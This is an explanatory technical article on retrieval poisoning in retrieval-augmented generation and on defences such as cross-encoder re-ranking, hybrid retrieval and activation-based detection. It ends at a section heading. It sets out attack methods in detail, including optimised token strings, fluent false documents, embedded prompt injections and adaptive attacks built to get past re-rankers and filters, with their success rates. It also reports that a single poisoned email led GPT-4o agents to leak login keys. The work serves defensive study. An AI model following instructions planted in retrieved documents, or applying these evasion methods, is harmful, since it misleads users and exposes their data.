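# Defences against retrieval poisoning: re-ranking with a second model, outlier detection and instruction-tuned embeddings

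## How poisoned documents reach the answer, and where a defence can act

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a searchable collection of documents. The system fetches the documents that look most relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which writes its answer from them. Operators like RAG because a language model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes makes facts up, whereas a collection can grow every day and include private files. Chatbots that search the web and many company assistants work this way.

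Retrieval-augmented generation lets anyone who can add a document to the collection influence the answer. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker inserts a poisoned document, written so that the system will retrieve it for certain questions and so that it will change the model's reply. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can edit a Wikipedia page, publish a website that a crawler will pick up, or, as an insider, add a file to a company's own collection. They cite an estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

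Researchers have proposed many mitigations, and three are common: re-ranking the retrieved documents with a second model, filtering out anomalous documents, and using embeddings (numerical representations of text) meant to separate data from commands. Each acts at a different point on the path from document to answer, so this section describes that path first.

### One question, step by step

In an example from Zou and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

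Before anyone asks a question, software splits long documents into chunks, because a whole article covers too many subjects for a single search entry. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues cut the December 2018 English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 chunks of 100 words. Researchers usually call each chunk a document or a passage. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The open-source models tested in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) produce between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text.

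When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it as well and looks for the documents whose numbers lie closest. This is dense retrieval. Older search methods such as BM25 score a document by the words it shares with the question; a dense retriever compares only the two lists of numbers. It does so in one of two common ways. The dot product multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity then divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their direction counts:

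cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The retriever returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. In most of the experiments below, *k* is five.

Some systems add a re-ranker. They first retrieve a larger batch, perhaps fifty documents, and the re-ranker rescores them and keeps the best few. The retriever has to embed the question and documents separately so that the operator can prepare millions of documents in advance. A re-ranker such as a cross-encoder reads the question and one document together, which is too slow for a whole collection but fast enough for fifty documents. Finally, the generator, a language model, receives the question, the selected documents and the operator's standing instructions, and writes the answer.

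A toy example with three numbers per text shows how an inserted document gets ahead. The vectors are invented.

| Text | Vector | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | | |
| Honest document on OpenAI's leadership | (4, 4, 2) | 6 | 16 | 0.889 |
| Poisoned document naming Tim Cook | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | 20 | 0.952 |
| Document on apple orchards | (6, 2, −3) | 7 | 4 | 0.190 |

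For the honest document, the sum is 1×4 + 2×4 + 2×2 = 16, and 16 divided by 3×6 is 0.889. The poisoned document scores 20 divided by 3×7, or 0.952, and ranks first because the formula does not account for whether a document is true. If the system keeps one document, the generator receives only the poisoned one. If it keeps two, the generator has to choose between them.

The ranking also depends on the similarity measure. Doubling every number in the honest document's vector gives (8, 8, 4). Its cosine similarity is still 0.889, but its dot product rises to 32, above the poisoned document's 20. A document can therefore rank higher under the dot product just by having a longer vector, and some attacks exploit this.

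To be retrieved, a poisoned document only has to rank above the honest document in *k*-th place. Chang and colleagues measured this threshold on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The fifth-best honest document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where their attack succeeded, and as high as 0.82 where it failed. A question that many honest documents answer well is therefore harder to poison than an obscure one. The size of the collection made no observable difference.

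### The two conditions and the 2024 baseline

Zou and colleagues reduced the attacker's problem to two conditions. The *retrieval condition* requires the poisoned document to be among the *k* documents the retriever returns. The *generation condition* requires the generator to give the attacker's chosen answer when given that document. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. For example, a document containing only the question would match it almost perfectly but supply no answer.

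The PoisonedRAG paper tested its attack on 100 factual questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-4 invented a wrong answer to each question, and the attacker inserted five poisoned documents per question, the same number the system retrieved. The attacker could neither read the collection nor query the generator. On Natural Questions, a benchmark with 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, the paper also tested simpler attacks that met only one of the two conditions, or met both only some of the time.

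| What the attacker inserted | Share of the five retrieved documents that were poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Strings tuned for retrieval only | 99% | 1% |
| Strings tuned to steer the generator only | 0% | 2% |
| A false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the chosen answer | 73% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 97% |
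| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 100% | 97% |

The top three rows are the best evidence for the two conditions, since a document achieves almost nothing if it is always retrieved but has nothing persuasive in it, or if it is persuasive but isn't retrieved. The false statement alone still succeeded on 69% of questions, although it wasn't written to target the retriever, because it was about the same subject as the question.

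When Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers, PoisonedRAG succeeded without access to the retriever on 97% of items from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight generators, its success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. In the Wikipedia experiment, with 21 million chunks, it ranged from 94% to 100%. Zou and colleagues summarise this as about 90% success with five documents per question in a database of millions. The attack was less successful against an agent, a program in which the model controls what is looked up and when, reaching 72%, 58% and 52% on the three benchmarks. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen answer appeared anywhere in the reply, and their own reading of the replies gave rates within eight percentage points of the automatic count.

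The 2024 set-up favoured the attacker, because five poisoned documents could fill all five retrieval slots and leave no room for an honest one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and checked 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions. For most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant, so five planted documents would outnumber the honest evidence. When they allowed PoisonedRAG only one document per question, its success rate fell to between 48% and 83%, depending on the benchmark and the generator.

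Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one poisoned document. Its success rate was 84% to 98% on the same benchmarks and generators, and it remained effective when the system retrieved 30 documents instead of five. The attacker does need to know the correct answer, because the document is written to dispute it directly. One countermeasure they tested, giving the generator more correct knowledge, cut the success rate of single-document PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but that of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80%. This result is a challenge for any defence that relies on honest documents outnumbering poisoned ones, or on poisoned documents arriving in groups.

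Both teams used generators from the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o era. Newer models may handle conflicting documents differently, but there is little sign so far that scale alone helps. Using a different attack, Chang and colleagues tested eleven open models, including Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and found that larger ones were no safer.

### Strings, falsehoods and instructions

Poisoned documents come in three kinds, which differ in how they win retrieval and in what they do to the generator.

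An **optimised token string** is a sequence of word fragments that a computer search has tuned until its embedding lies close to those of the target questions. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested 50-token strings that read as gibberish. Each was designed to match a whole population of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled questions, a single string appeared among the top 20 results for 84.2% of the test questions from Natural Questions, and 50 strings covered 99.4%. Other retrievers were less vulnerable, and on one of them 50 strings reached only 18.8% of questions. With 500 strings, however, the attack reached at least half the questions on every single-vector retriever in the main comparison.

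These percentages measure how often passages appear in the search results, but gibberish seldom changes an answer (1% in the table above). To make the text carry a message, Zhong and colleagues kept a false sentence fixed at the start of the string and tuned the rest. Ten such passages appeared in the search results for 59.6% of questions.

A **fluent false statement** is ordinary prose that is untrue. CorruptRAG's documents are of this kind, as are PoisonedRAG's when the attacker has no access to the retriever. The generator gives the wrong answer because it relies on the false text. These documents closely resemble legitimate ones, although PoisonedRAG's repeat the wording of the question, which a filter may detect.

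An **embedded instruction**, or prompt injection, is text that the model follows as a command instead of treating as content. Chang and colleagues found that plain instructions never reached the top five results for ordinary questions on any of the eleven collections they tried. When they put a short optimised string in front, often only five to ten tokens, a single document was retrieved almost every time on most of the collections. Such a document combines two kinds of poisoning, using the string to get retrieved and the instruction to cause the harm. Preparing one cost as little as $0.21 per question on a commercial embedding service. In one trial, a single poisoned email led a group of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o to hand over secret login keys in more than 80% of attempts.

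A defence aimed at one kind of poisoned document can be useless against another. Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model, to score passages by how probable their wording was, and this separated their poisoned passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Zou and colleagues tried the same idea on PoisonedRAG, using perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text), but a filter that caught most of the poisoned documents also discarded a large fraction of the honest ones.

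The strings that Zhong and colleagues built also had unusually long vectors, which can raise a dot-product score, as the toy example showed. Capping the length of every vector cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of questions for which the retriever found a right passage fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. But the cap does little against fluent documents, which don't depend on long vectors. PoisonedRAG was as successful under cosine similarity, which ignores length, as under the dot product in most of its tests.

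### Attackers and measurements

Nearly all of this research uses the same threat model. The attacker can add a few documents but cannot change the user's question, the retriever or the generator, and cannot read the rest of the collection. How much the attacker knows varies from study to study.

In a *white-box* setting the attacker can inspect the parameters of the target model, usually the retriever. This is plausible because many systems use a publicly available one. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, an Nvidia product whose default embedding model anyone can download. In a *black-box* setting the attacker cannot inspect the parameters, but researchers differ on what other access to allow. Zou's black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever, whereas Chang's may send it texts and see their embeddings, up to 150,000 times per document in the default configuration. Two "black-box"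 results may therefore assume attackers with quite different abilities. More knowledge does not always help the attacker. On HotpotQA with PaLM 2, PoisonedRAG did better without access to the retriever (99%) than with it (94%), and Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning the text to the retriever slightly damages its meaning.

An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence is in place and writes documents to pass it, with or without white-box access to the retriever. Security researchers generally assume that the opponent will learn how the system works, so testing a defence only against attacks written before it existed is a weak test. Zhong and colleagues warned that a future attacker could tune strings for natural wording as well as for similarity, which would defeat the GPT-2 filter. Chang and colleagues report that adaptive versions of their attack reliably got past the existing defences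 they evaluated.

The main measure for the whole system is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. This rate and accuracy need not add up to 100%, because a system under attack may also give a wrong answer other than the attacker's. Even without an attack, the default system of Zou and colleagues answered only 70% of its Natural Questions items correctly.

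Evaluating filters requires two further measures. The *miss rate* is the share of poisoned documents that a filter lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unpoisoned documents that it removes. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to detect malicious text. It had a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% against embedded instructions, but 90% and 20% against CorruptRAG.

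At those rates, in a batch of 10,000 clean documents and 100 poisoned ones, the detector would remove 95 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones if the poison consists of embedded instructions. If it consists of CorruptRAG texts, the detector would remove 10 poisoned documents and 2,000 clean ones. Deleting a fifth of the batch at random would remove about 20 poisoned documents. After filtering, the attack success rate is 6% for embedded instructions and 94% for one version of CorruptRAG.

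Most detectors output a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more poison but also removes more honest text. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned document as more suspicious than a random honest one, and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC can be misleading when poison is rare. Five poisoned documents among the 2,681,468 in Natural Questions are roughly one in half a million, and a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would delete about 26,800 honest documents. If the same filter checked only the five documents retrieved for a question, it would delete far fewer honest ones.

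### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Embedded instructions are already on the public web. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for known injection phrases, then sorted the hits with its Gemini model and human reviewers. Its post, which Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates to 23 April 2026, describes pranks, attempts to make assistants promote a business, and a small number of mostly crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count.

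*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed instances of injection on 11,722 pages, the great majority from a search of 1.2 billion addresses. The researchers then showed such pages to 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The models were given the pages directly, so these figures apply only to the generation condition. An instruction that also had to appear in search results would succeed less often.

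False statements have also worked, at least in a demonstration. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter recounts how he published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. Hardly any honest pages addressed the question, so his had little competition. Microsoft (2026) has observed companies trying to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants, but through links that alter the assistant's memory, which bypasses document retrieval.

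How common deliberate falsehoods or optimised strings are remains unknown. Both large scans searched for telltale instruction phrases, and a well-written lie contains none.

### Where the mitigations sit, and what each assumes

Re-ranking acts between the retriever and the generator. It assumes that a poisoned document ranks highly because of a quirk in one retriever, so a second model will rank the same text lower. There is good evidence for this with optimised strings, since strings tuned for Contriever worked on a fine-tuned version of the same model less than 0.5% of the time. The shorter strings of Chang and colleagues transfer better between models. Those tuned on OpenAI's embedding model reached the top five for 74% of questions on average across the eight models tested, while those tuned on a small Qwen model did so for 10% of questions on OpenAI's model. A fluent falsehood about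 OpenAI's chief executive is relevant to the question, so a second model may also rank it highly. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 70% to 82% of questions against a RAG design in which a separate model grades the relevance of each document.

Filters can act when a document enters the collection or after the retriever has fetched it. They rely on poisoned text differing measurably from legitimate text, for example in its wording, the attention it receives from the generator, or the position of its embedding relative to the others. Whether such a difference exists depends on the kind of poison and on whether the attacker knows which property the filter measures.

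The third mitigation covers two techniques that have little in common except the word "embedding". One is an instruction-tuned embedding model, which is part of the retriever and takes a task description along with the question, such as "find passages that answer this question". It would help only against poisoned passages that resemble the question but don't fit the task description. A passage that gives a false answer still fits the description, so this defence would not stop it.

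Role-marked token embeddings work inside the generator, representing each token differently depending on whether it is instruction or data. This defence assumes that a poisoned document does harm by getting the generator to follow instructions in it. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler measure with the same aim, a standing warning to the generator about instructions in its documents. The warning lowered the success rate of embedded instructions from 78% to 63% but left that of one version of CorruptRAG at 94%, because its documents make false claims without giving instructions.

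## Re-ranking with a cross-encoder

Re-ranking protects a system only when the second model ranks poisoned documents lower than the retriever did. The second model is usually a cross-encoder, a fairly small language model. Operators mostly install it to improve search results, so any protection against poisoning is a side effect.

### How a cross-encoder scores a document

A retriever compares the embeddings of a question and a document, not the texts themselves. The document's embedding is computed before anyone asks a question, so a single list of numbers has to summarise everything the document might be useful for.

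A cross-encoder joins the question and the document into one text, splits that text into tokens (words or word fragments) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's representation with a weighted average of information from all the tokens in both texts, and the model works out the weights from the tokens themselves. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the token "CEO" can take most of its information from the words "chief executive" in the document, and later layers can combine that match with the mention of OpenAI next to it. After the last layer, the model takes a single vector *h*, usually the one belonging to a marker at the start of the text, and converts it into a score:

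s(q, d) = w · h + b

Developers train *w* and *b* along with the rest of the model. They show the model pairs of questions and passages, often from MS MARCO, and adjust it until the passages people marked as relevant score higher than the others. MonoT5, a re-ranker that appears in both of the main studies below, instead scores each pair by the probability that the next word is "true" as opposed to "false". "True" here means that the passage is relevant to the question, whether or not its claims are correct.

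A system cannot compute cross-encoder scores in advance, because each one depends on the question. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured an added delay of 120 milliseconds for MiniLM-L6-v2, a cross-encoder with 22 million parameters, and 340 milliseconds for MonoT5-base, which has 220 million. If 120 milliseconds is the time for fifty documents, scoring all 2,681,468 passages in Natural Questions would take about an hour and three quarters per question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, notes that re-ranking only the retriever's candidates lets the second model use richer signals than the first search, because it has so few documents to read.

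The argument for re-ranking as a defence is that an attacker tunes a string to one particular retriever. Very different texts can have nearly the same embedding, so the attacker can search for a string, even gibberish, whose embedding ranks highly. In the toy example of the previous section, the poisoned document ranked first because its vector was (2, 3, 6), and any other text with that vector would have ranked first too. A cross-encoder has different parameters and never computes that vector, so there is no particular reason to expect MiniLM to give a high score to a string tuned for Contriever. A long vector doesn't help the string either, since the cross-encoder doesn't multiply a document vector by a question vector.

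The argument is weaker for fluent documents, which rank highly partly because they really are about the question.

### From 88% to 13%

The largest reported effect comes from an experiment by Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. They objected that earlier attacks had been tested on simpler systems than the ones companies run. Those simpler systems indexed whole documents and had no re-ranker. Their own tests used questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, three retrievers (Contriever, ANCE and DPR), two re-rankers (MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base) and six generators, ranging from LLaMA-2-7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

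They ran each attack against a system with only a retriever and a generator, and against one that split documents into chunks, retrieved and re-ranked them, and gave the highest-ranked ones to the generator. The table shows the attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retriever and generator only | With chunking and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
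| RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| CRCP | 92.81% | 92.19% |

The version of PoisonedRAG used here is a black-box attack, as is RAG Paradox, while Joint-GCG tunes its text against the retriever and the generator at the same time. The pattern was similar across all six generators and three benchmarks. In the fuller pipeline, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 12% to 17% of questions and Joint-GCG on 27% to 37%.

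Chunking and re-ranking reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. GPT-4o answered 46.15% of the Natural Questions items correctly in the simpler system and 45.09% in the fuller one. With PoisonedRAG's documents in the collection, its accuracy was 32.60% in the simpler system and 40.27% in the fuller one, so chunking and re-ranking recovered over half of the accuracy lost to the attack.

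Nie and colleagues designed the attack in the last row, CRCP (Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning), after seeing the others fail. Each passage in its documents makes sense alone, addresses the question and supports the attacker's answer. The attacker checks them against a re-ranker as well as a retriever. CRCP succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions in the fuller pipeline across all benchmarks and generators.

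The CRCP attacker doesn't see the victim's model parameters or exact chunk settings. In the main experiments, the attacker uses open-source models from the same family as the victim's. Nie and colleagues say a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO is a good enough substitute when the attacker has nothing closer, because poison transfers well between re-rankers, but the table they cite for this contains a different experiment. They also tested CRCP against four other published defences, which lowered its success rate to between 65% and 86%. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar documents, lowered the rate the most, to 69%.

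### How much of the fall is due to the re-ranker

The fuller pipeline in the table adds both chunking and re-ranking, so the fall from 88.20% to 13.25% can't be attributed to re-ranking alone.

One measurement in the study looks at chunking alone. Nie and colleagues define a signal retention rate, which compares the best chunk of a poisoned document with the whole document:

retention = (highest similarity of any chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

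Retention is the similarity of a document's best chunk divided by that of the whole document, and is calculated without a re-ranker. If a document has a similarity of 0.90 and its best chunk only 0.45, the retention is 0.5. With chunks of 128 characters, roughly twenty words, the median retention was 0.319 for PoisonedRAG and 0.807 for CRCP. All of PoisonedRAG's documents fell below 0.70, the level above which Nie and colleagues found that re-rankers reliably kept a chunk. Splitting documents into chunks this small would have severely weakened PoisonedRAG even before re-ranking.

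Larger chunks do less damage. With 512-character chunks, PoisonedRAG's median retention works out at about 0.71, just above the threshold. The main comparison probably used this size, because CRCP only came close to its headline rate with 512-character chunks. With 128-character chunks, CRCP's success rate was around 80% to 86%, and it fell to between 70% and 77% when the system embedded each document whole and split it afterwards. If the main comparison did use 512 characters, about half of PoisonedRAG's documents kept enough similarity to survive chunking, but the attack succeeded on only 13% of questions. The re-ranker would then account for a substantial share of the fall.

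The median retention of 0.319 is surprisingly low for PoisonedRAG's documents, which repeat the question. A typical question from Natural Questions fits easily into 128 characters, and in Zou and colleagues' experiments, documents that contained only the question filled every retrieval slot. A chunk that includes the whole question should therefore keep nearly all of the similarity.

Nie and colleagues also removed parts of CRCP one at a time and ran each weakened version against the full pipeline. Because the attack changed and the defences did not, the results are only indirect evidence of which defence was effective. The figures are again for Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

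| Version of CRCP | Attack success rate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.19% | |
| Ignores the re-ranker's score | 55.8% | 36.4 |
| Ignores whether each passage is coherent | 43.4% | 48.8 |
| Ignores where chunk boundaries might fall | 61.3% | 30.9 |
| Considers only the retriever | 14.2% | 78.0 |

An attacker who ignores the re-ranker loses 36 points, and one who ignores chunk boundaries loses 31, so both parts of the pipeline seem to matter by similar amounts. We can't work out exact shares from the table because the effects overlap. The three single losses add up to 116 points, but removing all three parts together leads to a loss of only 78. A coherent passage, for example, probably helps with both chunking and re-ranking.

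Nie and colleagues also make errors in describing these results. They call the re-ranker's score the most important ingredient and say that ignoring coherence lowers success by 19 points, but their table gives 48.8 points. In another test, they cut the weight of the re-ranker's score to a quarter of its usual value, and success fell to 45.3%, which is lower than the 55.8% from ignoring the score completely. These problems don't overturn the finding that older attacks do much worse in a fuller pipeline, though the exact size of the fall is less certain. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, also reports that re-ranking can strongly reduce the effectiveness of earlier attacks, but that a new attack with very small changes to the text gets past it, even with a single document.

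### A much smaller effect on SilentRetrieval

Qian tested the effect of adding only a re-ranker. His attack, SilentRetrieval, inserts one poisoned document per question, based on the clean passage that the retriever ranks first. The attacker has white-box access to the retriever, Contriever, and edits the passage to include a false answer while still ranking highly. The poisoned documents read almost normally, with an average perplexity under GPT-2 of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for clean passages.

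The main tests used 3,452 questions and 361,000 passages from Natural Questions, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the generator. Qian reports the top-10 hit rate, the share of questions for which the poisoned document appears among the top ten results. He also had GPT-4 judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer, which is stricter than checking whether the reply contains it.

| System | Top-5 hit rate | Top-10 hit rate | Attack success rate |
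|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Retriever and re-ranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid retrieval and re-ranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The re-ranker, MiniLM-L6-v2, cut the top-10 hit rate by 11.4 points and the attack success rate by 10.7 points. In every row, the attack success rate is about three quarters of the top-5 hit rate (57.5/76.8 and 46.8/62.4 are both 0.75). Since the generator reads five documents, this suggests that re-ranking helped only by keeping some poisoned documents out of those five, and that the generator was as likely as before to repeat a poisoned document's claim when it read one.

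Larger re-rankers did somewhat better. MiniLM-L12-v2, with 33 million parameters, lowered the top-10 hit rate to 68.9% and took 180 milliseconds. MonoT5-base has nearly seven times as many parameters and takes almost twice as long, but lowered the rate only to 68.4%. On these results, a larger cross-encoder is worth using up to a point, but most of the benefit comes from the first increases in size.

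A larger collection lowered the hit rate by about as much as the small re-ranker did. When Qian expanded the collection from 361,000 passages to 21 million, the top-10 hit rate fell from 84.6% to 74.2%, though he tested the larger collection on a sample of 1,500 questions. Chang and colleagues found no such effect with their attack.

### Hybrid retrieval

Hybrid retrieval combines a dense retriever with a keyword search such as BM25. One common method rescales both scores to lie between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

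score = α × (vector score) + (1 − α) × (keyword score)

Suppose α is 0.5. An optimised string with a vector score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1 gets 0.55 overall. A legitimate document with a vector score of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.9 gets 0.85 and ranks above it. But a fluent false statement that repeats the question's wording might have a vector score of 0.9 and a keyword score of 1.0, which gives it 0.95 and ranks it above both. These scores are invented, but they illustrate why the method ought to stop optimised strings but may miss fluent false statements.

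In Qian's tests, hybrid retrieval alone lowered the top-10 hit rate by 5.4 points, and using both hybrid retrieval and re-ranking lowered it by 17.3 points. This is slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, so the two measures seem to stop largely different documents. With both in use, the attack success rate was 41.5%.

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) reports a far stronger effect from hybrid retrieval without a cross-encoder. The attack uses two poisoned documents that must be retrieved together. Thornton tuned 50 such pairs to the vector search on a collection of 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. With vector search alone, both documents appeared in the top five for 38% of the attacks. With hybrid retrieval, this fell to 0% at all three mixing weights he tried.

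Two other results in the same paper limit what an operator can conclude from that zero. When the attacker tuned the documents for keyword search as well, 20% to 44% of attacks succeeded. Thornton ran this test on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where poisoned documents have less competition, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 38%. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, both documents were in the top results in all 25 attacks, with or without keyword search. Thornton still counts these attacks as failures, because the documents also appeared for harmless questions and would have been easy to notice.

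### When the attacker knows about the re-ranker

Qian also tested an adaptive attacker, who writes the document using scores from a cross-encoder in the same family as the defender's.

| Defence | Top-10 hit rate, ordinary attack | Top-10 hit rate, adaptive attack | Attack success rate, ordinary | Attack success rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranker | 73.2% | 79.4% | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid retrieval and re-ranker | 67.3% | 71.6% | 41.5% | 44.1% |

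Against the re-ranker alone, the adaptive attacker regained 6.2 of the 11.4 points that re-ranking had taken off the top-10 hit rate. Against the combined defence, the attacker regained only 4.3 of 17.3 points, because the document had to score well with the retriever, the keyword search and the cross-encoder while still reading naturally. Preparing a document took 42 minutes against the re-ranker and 51 against the combination, up from 15. The extra time is a nuisance for an attacker who wants to poison thousands of questions, but it hardly matters for a single question.

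The adaptive test covers only MiniLM-L6-v2, the smallest of the three re-rankers. Qian leaves the larger ones to future work, so his results don't show whether the extra protection from MonoT5-base would hold up against an attacker who prepared for it. CRCP gives some reason to doubt it. Its documents were designed from the start to account for re-ranking, and with 512-character chunks they succeeded on roughly 90% of questions against both MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base.

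The strongest defence in Qian's tests combined hybrid retrieval and the re-ranker with majority voting. The generator answered from each retrieved document separately, and the system chose the most common answer. Voting over five documents reduced the attack success rate to 25.6%, but the whole process took six times as long. With ten documents, the rate was 21.3% and the delay was eleven times the original.

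### Why the two studies differ so much

Nie and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG lost about 85% of its effectiveness in the fuller pipeline, whereas re-ranking reduced SilentRetrieval's effectiveness by about 19%. The choice of re-ranker can't explain much of this gap, since both studies included MonoT5 and it made only a modest difference to the hit rate in Qian's study.

Chunking explains some of the difference between the two studies. Qian's poisoned documents were about as long as an ordinary passage and were indexed whole, so the false claim stayed with the text that got it retrieved. The largest chunks in the other study were 512 characters, shorter than the 100-word chunks that Zou and colleagues used for Wikipedia.

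The two teams also counted success differently. In Nie and colleagues' simpler system, 88.20% of GPT-4o's replies to PoisonedRAG contained the attacker's answer and 32.60% contained the correct one. These figures add up to more than 100%, so if they cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both answers and still counted as successes for the attacker. Qian's judge would probably have rejected many of those. When Qian ran PoisonedRAG with one document per question, the success rate was 64.3% by text matching and 48.2% by the judge, and a higher starting rate makes the later fall look larger.

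The rest of the gap probably comes from the poisoned documents. SilentRetrieval starts from the passage that already best matched the question, so a cross-encoder can be expected to rank a lightly edited version highly. Qian also tested the same documents, which were tuned on Contriever, on five other retrieval systems, including commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere. They reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions. The gibberish strings of Zhong and colleagues hardly worked even on a close relative of the model they were tuned for.

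This last explanation isn't fully satisfying, because black-box PoisonedRAG documents are also readable and answer the question. They also lost far less effectiveness when Zou and colleagues tested them against a model that graded each document's relevance, a result much closer to Qian's than to a fall to 13%. Until someone runs the same documents through both pipelines, an operator is safer assuming that re-ranking has the smaller effect. The attacker chooses what kind of document to write, and SilentRetrieval lost only a fifth of its effectiveness even before it included any way to evade a re-ranker.

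### Looking inside the cross-encoder

A cross-encoder computes many internal values, called activations, and reduces them to one score, so two documents with the same score can have quite different activations. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cross-Encoder Guardian RAG (CEG-RAG), a system that uses these activations to look for poisoned documents. It adds a detector to a re-ranker that the operator may already be running.

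The detector learns through multi-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to groups of items. Each group is the set of chunks retrieved for one question, and a group is poisoned if it contains at least one poisoned chunk. From many such groups, the detector learns to detect whether a new set is poisoned and which chunks are responsible. CEG-RAG then replaces the suspicious chunks with others, so that the generator receives the same amount of text as before.

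Moradi and colleagues tested CEG-RAG under a poisoning attack on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of poisoned chunks, and they describe its false-positive rate as very low. The attack success rate fell by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that used to succeed on 90% of questions would now succeed on about 10%. The system also restored correct answers to questions that the attack had spoiled, and the protection held with different re-rankers.

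These results are better than those re-ranking alone achieved against SilentRetrieval, but the attacks were different, and Moradi and colleagues mention no adaptive attacker in their abstract. That omission matters particularly for this design because many cross-encoders are open to download, so an attacker who guesses which one the operator uses can compute the same activations and train a similar detector to test attacks against. Qian's adaptive attacker recovered about half of the lost hit rate with access only to a cross-encoder's score. Only a test could show whether activations are harder to imitate than scores.

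### Relevant and false

A better cross-encoder would not solve the underlying problem, because cross-encoders are trained to recognise relevance. The people who labelled MS MARCO marked passages that answered a question but did not record whether those passages contradicted the facts. Nie and colleagues observe that re-rankers favour coherent passages that directly contain an answer. Honest documents often have those qualities, but so do well-written false ones, and an attacker has the advantage of writing for one particular question.

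Human readers had similar trouble in Qian's study. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents without being told which were poisoned. They flagged 83.3% of the gibberish passages as suspicious, but only 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of the honest ones. The difference between the last two rates was not statistically significant. A cross-encoder is even less equipped to detect such passages than the annotators, who had some general knowledge and were looking for something wrong.

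Cross-encoders are therefore most useful against documents that ranked highly for a bad reason, such as strings tuned to one retriever or text that stops making sense when the system splits it into chunks. Because they output only a number, they also avoid a weakness of re-rankers built on large language models, which may follow instructions hidden in a document. But for the query "Who runs OpenAI?", a cross-encoder will probably rank a short passage naming Tim Cook as chief executive above an accurate history of the company that mentions Sam Altman in its fourth paragraph, because the short passage matches the question better.

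## Re-ranking with a large language model

A large language model has general knowledge that a small cross-encoder lacks, such as who runs OpenAI, so it might rank a false passage lower even when the passage matches the question well. Operators choose these models mainly because they rank well, so any protection is again a side effect. But an attacker can put instructions in a document, and the model may follow them.

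### Four ways to ask for a ranking
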